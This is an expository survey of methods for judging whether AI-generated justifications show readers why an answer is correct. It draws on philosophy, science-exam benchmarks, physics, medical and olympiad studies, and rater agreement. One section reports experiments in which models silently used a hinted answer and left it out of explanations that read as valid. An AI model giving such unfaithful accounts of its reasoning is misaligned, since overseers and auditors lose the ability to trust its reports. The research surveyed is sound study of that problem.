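# Evaluating whether AI-generated justifications show readers why an answer is correct

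## What it means to justify an answer to a reader

A question-answering system is a computer program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Many such systems also return a justification, a short text that gives the reason the answer is correct. Early expert systems, which reached decisions by applying rules that specialists had written down, printed those rules as their explanation. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, this proved inadequate, and developers turned to justifications, meaning arguments for a particular decision. Language models now write fluent justifications on almost any subject, so the hard part is now judging whether a given justification is good.

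One fifth-grade science exam question reads "Which organism is a producer?" The options are frog, mushroom, grass and lizard, and the answer is grass. Jansen, Sharp and colleagues (2017), in *Framing QA as Building and Ranking Intersentence Answer Justifications*, built a system that searched study guides, flashcards and dictionaries for sentences that together would justify an answer. For this question it found two. The first is "Grass is a green, leafy plant that often covers the ground." The second, from a science dictionary, defines a producer as an organism that makes its own food and is food for others, "usually a green plant". The inference from these facts to the answer is that grass is a green plant and green plants are typically producers, so grass is a producer. Two of the paper's authors rated the justifications, and this pair earned "good", the top mark on their four-point scale.

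The reader still has to fill some gaps. The dictionary definition goes from producers to green plants, but the question requires going from green plants to producers. Neither sentence rules out the mushroom or mentions photosynthesis, the process by which plants make food from light, water and carbon dioxide. A ten-year-old who has just had the lesson on food chains will fill these gaps without noticing them, but one who missed it may not. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* concludes more generally that "being an explanation" depends on the text together with the reader's knowledge, the situation, and what the reader is trying to do, so it is not a property of the text itself. Calling a justification good therefore requires having some reader in mind.

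### Believing the answer and seeing why it is right

Suppose a pupil skips the justification and looks up the answer key, which lists C, grass. She has strong reason to believe the answer but still doesn't know why it is right.

The philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), traced this difference to an ambiguity in the word "why". A person who asks "why?" may want to know why something is the case or why anyone should believe it. Someone who hears that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and asks why is asking for evidence. Hempel argued that an adequate explanation of why something is the case also supplies potential grounds for believing it. The reverse doesn't hold, because an answer key can give a reader grounds for believing an answer without explaining why it is correct.

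A logically valid argument can give grounds for believing its conclusion without explaining it. Hempel borrowed an example from John Dewey, who noticed while washing dishes that soap bubbles swelled out from under upturned hot glasses and then shrank back. The bubbles swelled because the glass warmed the cool air trapped inside, and gases expand when they warm up. The argument "the bubbles first expanded and then receded, so they first expanded" is valid but explains nothing, because it contains no general law connecting one event to another. "Grass and oak trees are producers, so grass is a producer" fails in the same way.

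A true generalisation may not be enough to explain why an answer is correct. Hempel imagined a school board whose members all happen to be bald. Harry Smith's membership of the board is a good reason to believe he is bald, but it doesn't explain why he is. For the exam question, the generalisation that green plants make their own food does explain the answer.

Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* describes a prominent view, with roots in Aristotle, that a reader who moves from knowing that something is so to understanding why gains knowledge of its cause. Others think understanding requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives an example from Duncan Pritchard, in which a person learns from a reliable source that the moon's pull causes the tides but keeps asking questions until she grasps how it does so. Alison Hills makes a related point about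 testimony. A reader can accept an explanation on someone's word with only a dim sense of how it connects to the fact it explains. On Hills's account, a reader who understands can also draw further inferences from that connection. A pupil who can work out that moss is also a producer understands more than one who can only repeat "because it's a green plant," and this further understanding has to be tested separately.

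Philosophers disagree about whether a text can transmit understanding. Myles Burnyeat held that telling does not transmit understanding in the way it transmits knowledge. In a counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a colleague arrives late and says only "traffic", and the listener seems to understand perfectly well. But the listener already knows how traffic affects cars. Both sides could accept that a justification works only on a reader with the right background, which is roughly what the two sentences about grass suggest.

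### Four properties that come apart

Accuracy is whether an answer is correct or, for a whole exam, the share of questions the system answers correctly, whatever reasons it gives. The other three terms describe the justification. A justification is sound if its steps are true and support the answer. Its convincingness is the extent to which it leads a reader to accept the answer for the reason it gives. A reader who accepts an answer only because the system has been right before has not taken the justification into account. Its faithfulness is the extent to which it reports what actually led the system to its answer.

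These often occur together, but not always. The systems in the following table are imaginary, and the reader is a ten-year-old. In the second row, the exam lists the ghost pipe, a white woodland plant that feeds on fungi, instead of the lizard.

| Answer | Justification | How the system chose | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | Grass is soft and grows in parks. | By how often each option appears near "producer" in its texts | Accuracy only |
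| Ghost pipe | The ghost pipe is an embryophyte, and most embryophytes are photoautotrophs. | At random | Soundness only |
| Mushroom | A producer makes its own food, and a mushroom makes its own food underground. | At random | Convincingness only |
| Frog | "Frog" is the shortest of the four words. | By picking the shortest word | Faithfulness only |

The ghost pipe is an embryophyte (a land plant), and most embryophytes are photoautotrophs, which make their food from light. Both statements are true, and together they give good support to the answer that the ghost pipe is a photoautotroph. That answer is wrong because the ghost pipe is one of the exceptions. This could never happen if soundness required the steps to guarantee the answer, but everyday justifications seldom guarantee their answers. Soundness without accuracy is therefore possible but uncommon, at least for questions at this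 level.

The same row is also unconvincing, but only because of who is reading it. A botany student would easily follow the ghost pipe argument and might be wrongly convinced by it, but the mushroom's justification would not convince them.

Real systems also show the gap between answers and reasons. Jansen and colleagues looked at 100 questions that their system had answered incorrectly. For 45.1% of them, the system had built a good justification for the correct answer and ranked it among its top six.

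### Faithfulness is a question about the system

Of the four properties, only faithfulness can't be judged without the third column of the table. For the others, an examiner can check accuracy against the key, a biologist can check the steps, and a ten-year-old can read the justification.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans. In one of their examples, a separate component of a system writes a text about each decision, having learned to do so from explanations written by people. Its texts may be very plausible, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the system made the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the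 explanation.

They also warn against inferring faithfulness from how well users perform, and offer a fictional case. A program highlights words in its input, supposedly the ones that mattered to its decision. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the program works.

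Researchers therefore assess faithfulness with indirect tests on the model itself. For example, they may delete the words that an explanation marks as decisive and check whether the model's answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

A justification can show a reader why an answer is correct without being faithful to how the answer was reached. A geometry teacher who remembers an answer from last year can prove it on the board, and the proof serves her students just as well even though it doesn't report how she got the answer. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as explaining why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In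 Law* (2026) goes further and argues, with credit scoring as its example, that legal justification, which gives outward reasons for a result, is the proper standard for protecting people's rights.

Faithfulness matters a great deal, however, when the reader takes the justification as evidence about the system. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

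In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie (2026) show how hard the problem is to spot. They gave six small open models 450 questions drawn from three sets (school science, arithmetic, and yes/no questions of fact) and had each model write out its reasoning step by step before answering. They used two versions of the prompts, identical except that one included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. The models did better with the guess, and one, Mistral 8B, went from 17% to 75% on the yes/no questions.

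The researchers then collected 180 cases, 30 per model, in which the model was wrong without the guess and right with it. Depending on the model, 90 to 100% of the explanations in these cases left the guess out. Of the explanations that omitted it, 36 to 59% still read as logically correct, meaning that the steps were consistent and sufficient to reach the answer, so a reader who checked the logic line by line would have found nothing wrong. Working back from the percentages, 173 of the 180 explanations omitted the guess, and 87 of those 173 read as logically correct.

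The numbers need careful interpretation because one author did all the annotation and the sample contains only cases where the added guess flipped the answer. As Richards and colleagues stress, the sample therefore gives no rate for ordinary questions. The models are also far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. Some of the 87 explanations may be less misleading than they look. A guess can steer a model toward a derivation that the model then really uses, just as a student who looks up the answer may go on to work the problem properly. The explanation would still leave out the guess's influence, which is important, but its steps would be genuine. The experiment cannot distinguish this from an explanation the model made up to fit the answer.

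Either kind of explanation might serve a pupil who wants to learn how to solve the problem, but which kind the model produced matters to an auditor deciding whether to trust the model on the next thousand problems.

### Why the Aristo challenge asked for explanations

The exam questions came into this research through the Aristo challenge, which called for programs that could pass elementary school science and maths tests. Clark (2015), of the Allen Institute for AI, issued the challenge in *Elementary School Science and Math Tests as a Driver for AI*. He argued that the data-driven systems of the time could not answer questions beyond what some text explicitly stated, and could not "explain and discuss those answers". He wanted systems that could do both, for use in education, medicine and scientific discovery.

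One of Clark's sample questions shows why answering a question and explaining the answer seemed to belong together. Fourth graders are planning a roller-skate race, and the pupil must choose the best surface from gravel, sand, blacktop and grass. Word associations favor wrong answers, since "sand" goes with "surface" and "grass" with "race". Answering reliably requires combining several facts: skaters roll along a surface, skating works best on a smooth one, and blacktop is smooth. A program that combined these facts would have the material for an explanation. Jansen and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that 65% of such exam questions need some form of inference.

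Jansen and colleagues also argued that a patient or doctor would not trust a system that recommended invasive procedures without justifying them, and that a tool is more useful when people can recognise its mistakes as well as its successes. The exams also seemed to fit the purpose because, as Clark and Etzioni (2016) pointed out in *My Computer Is an Honor Student*, tests often ask pupils to explain their answers, particularly in higher grades.

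The scores that made the project famous did not measure explanation. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported 91.6% on the eighth-grade exam, counting only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Clark and colleagues excluded questions that call for a written answer, partly because most of these involve diagrams (all but 38 of 482 over thirteen years) and partly because they often require explanation. At the end, the paper lists explaining answers in natural language and discussing them with a user among the tasks still largely beyond the technology.

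## Scoring the answer and the justification separately

The 91.6% score on the New York eighth-grade exam doesn't measure how many of the correct answers came with a reason that a pupil could use. To find out, evaluators check each answer against the key, then separately rate its justification against a standard they set in advance. Each question falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the answer is correct and whether the justification is good.

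This two-by-two table yields two useful shares: how many of the correct answers have a good justification, and how many of all the questions have both. Zhang and Nguyen, in *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, call these the explanation score and the final score, and they call ordinary accuracy the answer score. The final score is the product of the other two:

final score = answer score × explanation score

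A system that answers 80% of questions correctly and justifies half of those answers well has a final score of 40%, the same as a system that answers 50% correctly and justifies 80% of those well. Someone who only needs answers should pick the more accurate system, but a reader who also wants to see why the answers are correct can't tell from accuracy alone that the two have the same final score.

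### The science exam results of 2017

Jansen and colleagues tested their sentence-combining system on 1,000 science questions from third to fifth grade. They compared it with a simpler retrieval baseline, which searches the same six sources for short passages but does not combine sentences from different places. The last column below is the product of the other two.

| System | Correct answers | Correct answers with a good justification | Both, as a share of all questions |
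|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-combining system | 42.9% | 56.7% | about 24% |
| Retrieval baseline | 40.2% | 45.3% | about 18% |

The two systems differ in accuracy by only 2.7 points, and Jansen and colleagues observed that differences under three points on these questions were seldom statistically significant. The share of questions with both a correct answer and a good reason was about six points higher for the sentence-combining system than for the baseline, an increase of a third.

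The answer score and the justification score have to come from the same system. Jansen and colleagues got their best accuracy, 44.5%, by having several versions of their system vote together with the baseline. Their abstract puts this figure next to the 57%, but they rated justifications only for the two separate systems in the table, so nobody can calculate a joint share for the voting version.

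The scoring behind the 24% was also lenient. Each system offered six justifications per question, and the question counted as well justified if at least one was good. The top justification may be a poor one, and a reader who sees all six has to work out which to trust.

Raters scored a justification "half" if it stated part of the inference but missed something critical. This group held a much larger share of the baseline's correct answers than of the sentence-combining system's (34.9% against 20.7%). If "half" counted as adequate, the baseline would be slightly ahead on justifications, 80.2% to 77.4%, and the joint shares would be almost equal at 32% and 33%. The sentence-combining system completes the inference more often, so its advantage appears only when raters require a complete one.

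The wrong answers also deserve a look. If the system had a good justification for the correct answer as often across all its wrong answers as in the sample of 100 (45.1%), the full table looks roughly like this:

| | Good justification for the correct answer | No good justification for it |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 24% | 19% |
| Answered incorrectly | 26% | 31% |

The bottom row is less certain than the top one because the researchers favoured short questions when choosing the sample. Single-sentence questions made up 96% of the 100 sampled questions but only 62% of the full set, and their answers may be easier to justify.

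By this estimate, the system assembled a good justification for about half of all the questions, but answered only half of those correctly. It built justifications for all four options and picked the option whose justification scored highest, so a good pair of sentences for "grass" could lose to a poor pair for "lizard". A developer can learn from this that the ranking needs work, but it doesn't help a reader, who never sees the justification that lost. Easy questions, which needed only a fact or definition, made up 58% of the wrongly answered questions with a good justification and 23% of the wrongly answered questions without one.

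### Good justifications for wrong answers

A language model today typically writes one justification, for the answer it gives. Very few wrong answers should then have good justifications. Sound reasons can support a wrong answer, as in the ghost pipe example, but this is rare. If many wrong answers have good justifications, the answer key or the rating standard is probably at fault.

Answer keys can be less reliable than they look. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects. They judged 16 of the reference answers to be wrong or physically defective, and they corrected the key for 14 of the 79 questions they went on to use. Under the original key, a correct answer to any of those 14 questions would have been marked wrong, and a sound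 justification for it would have looked like a good argument for a wrong answer.

The rating standard can be at fault if it rewards how a justification reads. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models took 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red-herring passage. The passage cut the share of correct answers from 62.2% to 49.1%, but the scores for explanation and coherence held up because the responses kept their form while their reasoning went wrong. A grader who relied on those scores would have missed the drop in accuracy.

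### What counts as a flaw

Yeadon and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence on how often strong models reach a correct answer despite a false step. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all frontier models at the time, solve the 79 physics questions in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the correct answer. Physicists checked 174 of the solutions for the first false step, AI models checked all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. They found a false step in 24 of the 154 correct solutions.

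Yeadon and colleagues then sorted these 24 by the role of the error in the solution. In eight, the error was in an approach that was later dropped or a step that was later repaired. In seven, it was in a side claim that the answer didn't need. In another seven, it was a slip in arithmetic or algebra that didn't affect the requested result. The remaining two solutions had no valid argument for their answer.

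One of the two questions asked what happens in a model of a violin when the player fits a mute to the bridge, including whether the last quantity in a list, a resonance frequency, goes up or down. The AI model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that an amplitude, a different item on the list, decreases. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many values in a certain physical spectrum lie below 14. The AI model argued that the non-zero values come in exactly equal pairs, but the two values in question are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so its count was still correct.

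The measured gap between answers and reasons therefore depends on which errors the evaluator counts. The table below starts with the strictest scoring rule and excludes one more kind of harmless error at each step.

| What disqualifies a correct solution | Solutions disqualified | Share of the 154 correct | Correct and well justified, out of all 237 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any false statement | 24 | 15.6% | 54.9% |
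| Any false statement outside dropped or repaired work | 16 | 10.4% | 58.2% |
| The same, but ignoring side claims | 9 | 5.8% | 61.2% |
| No valid argument for the answer | 2 | 1.3% | 64.1% |

About one correct answer in six has flawed reasoning according to the top row, and about one in 77 according to the bottom row. Both figures are accurate, and the right choice depends on what the reader will do with the text. The top row matters to a student who copies a worked solution into her notes, because she will copy the false side claim too. The bottom row is much more relevant to judging whether a justification shows why the answer is correct.

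Two is a small count, so a few different judgement calls would change it a lot, and Yeadon and colleagues present the cases as illustrations without claiming to show how common they are. The checkers also had the correct answers, which may have made it easier to overlook subtle errors in solutions that reached the right answer.

Another limit is that a missing derivation or an unsupported but plausible claim doesn't count as an error in this study. The 130 clean solutions are therefore free of false statements as far as the checkers could tell, but some may skip the step a reader needs. On Jansen and colleagues' scale, by contrast, a justification made of true sentences isn't rated "good" if it leaves out part of the inference.

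### Stricter and looser standards

Zhang and Nguyen tested 21 models on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and on 500 exam-style questions about Amazon's cloud services. They set a very demanding standard for justifications. To pass, a justification had to be correct and explain both why the chosen option is right and why each of the others is wrong. An AI judge compared each justification with a reference explanation.

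Every model's final score was lower than its answer score, by 10 to 26 points on GPQA and by 9 to 45 points on the cloud questions. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had the largest drop on both. Some of these failures were real errors in reasoning. Models derived a result that matched none of the options and picked the nearest one, and in one case a model got the product of a chemical reaction wrong but still counted the right number of oxygen atoms.

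Other justifications failed because they didn't explain why the rejected options were wrong, and Zhang and Nguyen don't say how many failures were of each kind. The distinction matters because the "good" pair of sentences about grass would fail here, since it doesn't rule out the mushroom. People can reasonably disagree about whether a good justification has to deal with the alternatives, because only a pupil torn between grass and mushroom needs it to.

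Some of the gap may also come from models lacking information about the judge's criteria. When Zhang and Nguyen put five worked examples with reasoning into the GPQA prompt, the drop for Llama 3.3 70B shrank from 26.3 to 19.9 points, and the drop for Claude Haiku 3.5 from 22.1 to 15.6. But most models hardly changed, and a few small ones did worse. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4, is several generations old, so the figures are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

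Reporting only the drop in points can also mislead. If the model got 40% of the answers right, a 20-point drop means that half of the correct answers failed on the explanation. If it got 80% right, the same drop means that only a quarter of them did. Reporting the answer score and the explanation score side by side avoids this problem.

The largest gap comes from small models. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) tested three open models with seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on arithmetic word problems, school science and questions that require facts from several documents. Depending on the model, 50 to 69% of the correct answers had flawed reasoning. Across models and tasks, the rate ranged from 44.3% for Mistral on arithmetic to 83.8% for Qwen on the multi-document questions.

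Advani gives the example of a model that works out 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and getting 12. The model should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 times 0.2 is 16, but the two errors cancel and the answer is correct. The justification would fail under any of the standards above.

It's less clear that the rest of the 50 to 69% are this bad. Three AI judges gave each step a score of 1, 0.5 or 0, and a solution counted as flawed if its average fell below 0.8. A four-step solution with one wrong step, or two half-right steps, averages 0.75 and counts as flawed. A ten-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.9 and passes, even if the whole argument depends on that step. Advani acknowledges that averaging can miss failures of the argument as a whole. The measure can therefore be too strict or too lenient, and the judges also make errors. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that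 AI graders gave full marks to between 16.6% and 74.8% of solutions with a correct answer and invalid reasoning, depending on the grader.

Small models very probably reach correct answers by bad reasoning more often than frontier models do. But the gap between Advani's 50 to 69% and Yeadon and colleagues' 1.3% reflects different standards as well as different models, and we can't tell from these two studies how much is due to each.

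### Medical rationales

The distinction matters to doctors because they may act on a model's reasons. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, on 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model chose the right diagnosis in 81.6% of them, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference materials, a difference that was not statistically significant.

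The researchers asked the model to write its justification in three parts: a description of the image, the relevant medical knowledge, and the reasoning. A physician from the relevant specialty then checked each part. Of the correct answers, 35.5% had a flaw in at least one part. The model misread the image in 27.2% of them, made reasoning errors in 12.4%, and got medical knowledge wrong in 8.9%. In one case it correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis without recognising that the two skin lesions in the pictures came from the same disease. The model matched physicians on the quiz, but these percentages imply that it gave both a correct answer and a flawless justification on only 109 of the 207 questions, or about 53%.

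*Medical thinking with multiple images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 720 radiology cases, each with about eight images and five possible diagnoses. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, got 54.9 to 57.2% right. To check the models' explanations, Yao and colleagues split each one into single steps and had GPT-5 label every step as true or false and as critical to the diagnosis or not.

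In GPT-5's own correct answers, 592 of 3,903 steps were wrong (15.2%), but only 52 of the 1,264 critical steps were (4.1%). As in the physics solutions, most errors were in steps the answer didn't depend on. GPT-5 graded these steps itself, although two medical experts who labelled a sample mostly agreed with it. The share of wrong steps is also different from the share of explanations that contain an error. If every explanation had ten steps and one error, 10% of the steps would be wrong, but all of the explanations would be flawed.

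Other evidence suggests that scores for the answer and the justification are closely correlated in real hospital cases. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard et al., 2026) tested ten models on patient records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of specialists agreed on reference diagnoses for 300 of the records. Three AI judges scored each model's diagnosis and its clinical reasoning from 1 to 5. Across cases, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more.

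If that holds up, scoring reasons separately adds little in this setting. But the judges saw the reference diagnosis but not the patient's record or the specialists' reasoning, so they could hardly check whether the reasoning they were scoring fitted the patient. A correct diagnosis may also have raised the score for the reasoning that came with it. If so, the correlation is partly a product of the method.

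One way around this is to compare justifications only where the answers are the same. *MedGuideX* (2026) trained a small model on clinical guidelines, and physicians compared that model's rationales with GPT-5's on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. The physicians didn't know which model wrote which rationale, and neither could win their preference by having a better diagnosis. But cases that both models get right are probably easier than average, so the comparison leaves out the cases where a clinician would rely on the reasons most.

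*Think Before You Locate* (2026) fixed the answer in another way. It gave a model the correct location of the finding in a set of medical images and had it write the rationale. Rationales that ended at a different location were discarded. One medical expert reviewed 2,000 of the remaining rationales and accepted 1,965 (98.25%). The other 35 had errors in reasoning even though every location was correct. The acceptance rate measures how well a model can argue for an answer it already has. Rationales from a model that has to find the answer itself could be much worse.

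The errors that matter most seem rarer in the 2026 figures than in the GPT-4V figures. But the studies used different cases and graders and counted different things, so they can't establish a trend.

### Competition proofs

In mathematics the justification can be the whole task. Some contests require only a final answer, usually a number, which a program can check against the key. Others, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), require a proof, and a contestant who gives the right answer without one gets very little credit.

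The rules for marking proofs are more lenient than the physicists' rules in one way and stricter in another, so the same solution could pass under one set and fail under the other. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) includes a 0-to-7-point rubric that gives a complete proof all 7 points even if the text also contains wrong attempts that the writer abandoned. Yeadon and colleagues would count a false statement in such an attempt as an error. But a proof with unjustified claims gets fewer than 6 points under the rubric, while the physicists accept plausible claims without support.

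The severity of a defect depends on how much the rest of the argument relies on the faulty step. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) have AI models find defects in long solutions and tag each one as neutral, minor, major or fatal. One example is a solution to a problem about sequences of whole numbers. To show that the gaps between successive terms eventually become constant, the solution claims that a certain polynomial has no roots of absolute value 1 or more other than 1. This is false, because in the simplest case the polynomial factors as (r − 1)(r + 2), so −2 is also a root. The rest of the solution depends on this step. A contestant could name the right sequences and still make this error in the proof. Wang and colleagues tested how well the AI models locate faulty steps, but they haven't validated the severity tags.

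At the level of the USA Mathematical Olympiad, the best models can now prove answers almost as well as they can find them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on new competitions as they appear. By May 2026 the strongest models had nearly perfect scores on its easier final-answer contests. On the six proof problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-5.5 scored 98%. A panel of AI judges graded the solutions first, and people reviewed all of them.

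Results from the 2026 IMO support the same conclusion. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) scored proofs strictly, giving 7 points to a complete proof and 0 to one missing any step the argument depends on. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems under this rule. Less capable models did not, and they failed Problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs.

Problem 3 also exposed a weakness in the AI-based grading. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports on a system built from Nemotron models that entered the contest officially and scored 30 of 42 points, one above the cutoff for a gold medal. The official graders gave four of its proofs full marks and the other two, for Problems 3 and 6, one point each. Both of the developers' AI-based evaluations had credited the system with solving both of those problems.

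The gap is easier to find at research level. MathArena includes 87 false claims drawn from recent research, and a model does well by refusing to go along with them. As of May 2026, models still often produced "proofs" of such claims. The usual order of marking doesn't work here, because the model's answer is the proof and there is no number to check before reading it.

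## Rating justifications by hand on a four-point scale

When a question has an answer key, a rater can take the answer as given and judge only how much of the inference the justification states. Jansen and colleagues used four ratings for this. A justification is "good" if it describes the inference a reader needs to reach the correct answer, and "half" if it gives part of that inference but misses something critical. It is "topical" if it discusses a similar subject without addressing the question, and "off-topic" if it has nothing to do with the question. Sharp, Surdeanu and colleagues (2017) applied the same scale to eighth-grade science questions in *Tell Me Why* and described "half" as a missing link between the question and the answer.

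Each paper gives an example question with a text at every level. One question asks how the producer and the consumer in a food chain interact, and the answer is that the consumer eats the producer for energy. The other asks which property of ice cores scientists use to predict how atmospheric changes will affect the climate, and the answer is the composition of ancient materials trapped in air bubbles. The table paraphrases the texts.

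| Rating | Food chain | Ice cores |
|---|---|---|
| Good | A primary consumer eats producers, which are plants. | Scientists use these cylinders of ice to study gases and particles trapped in air bubbles. |
| Half | A food chain starts with a producer and ends with a decomposer. | An ice core is a sample of old snow and ice containing air bubbles from earlier periods. |
| Topical | A herbivore depends on plants for most of its food and energy. | A vesicular texture has trapped air bubbles. |
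| Off-topic | A plate that moves suddenly releases a great amount of energy. | In a physical change, some properties of a material change. |

The "half" text about ice cores mentions the bubbles and their age but leaves out that scientists study what is inside them, which is the link to the atmosphere. The off-topic texts share words with their questions and answers ("energy" in one, "change" in the other), but this does not raise their ratings.

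The line between half and topical is less clear, and two careful raters might well disagree about it. A pupil who knows that herbivores are consumers and plants are producers could work out the answer from the topical text about herbivores, but she could hardly do so from the half text, which never mentions eating.

### Choosing the questions and hiding the source

Sharp and colleagues compared two systems that drew on the same collection of flashcard sentences. The baseline returned the sentences a search engine ranked highest. Their own system re-ranked the search results with a small neural network trained only on which answers were correct. For the ratings, they randomly chose 100 questions that both systems had answered correctly, so neither system had easier answers to justify. Jansen and colleagues had rated each system on the questions it answered correctly, so their two systems were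 rated on different sets of questions.

The shared set makes for a fairer comparison, but like the shared cases in *MedGuideX*, it probably leaves out the harder questions. It also leaves out wrong answers, which readers see too. Rating every question would include wrong answers, but the scale would need an extra rule for them. A "good" justification describes the inference to the correct answer, so a justification for a wrong answer cannot be good, however persuasive it is. Evaluators who want to include wrong answers can label the reasoning separately from the answer, as Yeadon and colleagues did with physics solutions.

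Raters should not know which system wrote a text. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (*Faithful or Just Plausible?*, 2026) had physicians and lay people rate replies from three AI models to 30 medical questions that members of the public had posted online. They showed each original post with its three replies in random order and hid the models' names. Blinding raters this way takes little effort and removes the most obvious source of bias, but it works less well when the systems write in recognisably different styles. In the 2017 study by Jansen and colleagues, a rater who had built both systems could probably have told one system's continuous passages from the other's combined sentences without labels.

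### Measuring agreement

At least two people should rate each text, and they should do it before they discuss it, since otherwise their agreement shows nothing about the scale. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of texts to which both give the same rating. This flatters the scale because two people who rated at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

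kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each rating.

*On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (Jansen, Smith and colleagues, 2021) covers longer explanations, which combine about six facts on average. Three science teachers, each with between 8 and 20 years in the classroom, spent several months rating 126,000 facts for their relevance to exam questions, with two teachers rating each fact. They also used a four-level scale. One question asked what sulphur pollution from fossil fuels contributes to (acid rain). The teachers rated the fact that sulphur dioxide emissions cause acid rain as "core", that burning fossil fuels causes pollution as "important", that coal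 is a fossil fuel as "extra detail", and that air contains carbon dioxide as "irrelevant".

The teachers gave the same rating 61% of the time, and kappa was 0.46. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 28%, so the teachers achieved 33 of the 72 possible percentage points above chance, or 46%. In 88% of their disagreements, they were only one level apart. The teachers reported that they differed mainly over thresholds, because some wanted more facts in an explanation and others preferred a minimal one. Ordinary kappa counts a one-level disagreement the same as a three-level one. Weighted kappa penalizes smaller disagreements less, so it is better suited to an ordered scale such as good, half, topical and off-topic.

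How well raters agree depends heavily on what they are judging. Before their main study, Yeadon and colleagues ran a pilot on nine physics questions. The lead author annotated the solutions to three of them as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six raters then independently scored 18 solutions to the other six questions. Pairs of raters agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on which step was wrong only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% when answers one step apart counted as agreement.

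These figures are not corrected for chance, which matters more for a yes/no judgement than for picking one step out of ten or so. A rough correction gives about 0.85, 0.72 and 0.33, assuming that the pilot solutions had the same mix of right and wrong as the main study and that random picks would match on the step about 15% of the time, as Yeadon and colleagues calculated for a later comparison. The gap narrows slightly, but the order stays the same. Raters can tell fairly reliably that something is wrong with an argument, but they are much less reliable at locating the error. Telling "half" from "good" needs a similar skill, because the rater has to notice a missing link.

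The instructions also changed as a result of the pilot. Raters disagreed most about how to treat a solution that tries an approach and then drops it, and their discussion led to the rule that a false statement in a dropped attempt still counts as an error.

Kappa can mislead when nearly all the texts deserve the same rating. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether 908 comments from reviews of research papers were correct. They agreed on 85.8% of the comments, but kappa was only 0.28, while another statistic, Gwet's AC1, was 0.82. The two differ because they estimate chance agreement differently, at about 80% for kappa and 21% for AC1. If most comments are correct, two raters who nearly always write "correct" will agree most of the time without reading anything, and kappa will be low despite their agreement.

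A high AC1 doesn't mean that the ratings are very informative, however. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two experts rated AI-written legal text from 1 to 5, and a version of Gwet's statistic for ordered scales never fell below 0.93. Yet they gave the same rating for the generality of the legal issue only 64.3% of the time. Their averages were 4.75 and 4.32, so most ratings were near the top of the scale, where it is hard to disagree by much. This could also happen on the four-point scale, now that strong models write a complete justification for most school questions. Evaluators should report how many texts received each rating next to any agreement figure.

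### Settling disagreements

Raters can settle a disagreement by discussing it, as the two raters in the 2017 study did, but the more confident one may prevail. Averaging avoids this but can produce a rating that neither rater gave. If one rates a justification "good" and the other rates it "topical", the average is "half". The 2021 study averaged the teachers' ratings and rounded up, so every one-level disagreement resulted in the higher rating. With strict and lenient raters in the pool, this raises the scores of all systems, though not necessarily by the same amount.

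Yeadon and colleagues had the lead author decide disputed cases without seeing who had proposed which label. This guards against favouring one source, but it makes the result depend on one person's judgement in the hardest cases. The lead author set the label for 42 of the 237 solutions in the main study, including 16 of the 24 that had a correct answer but a false step, which were the study's main focus.

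### Authors, experts and lay raters

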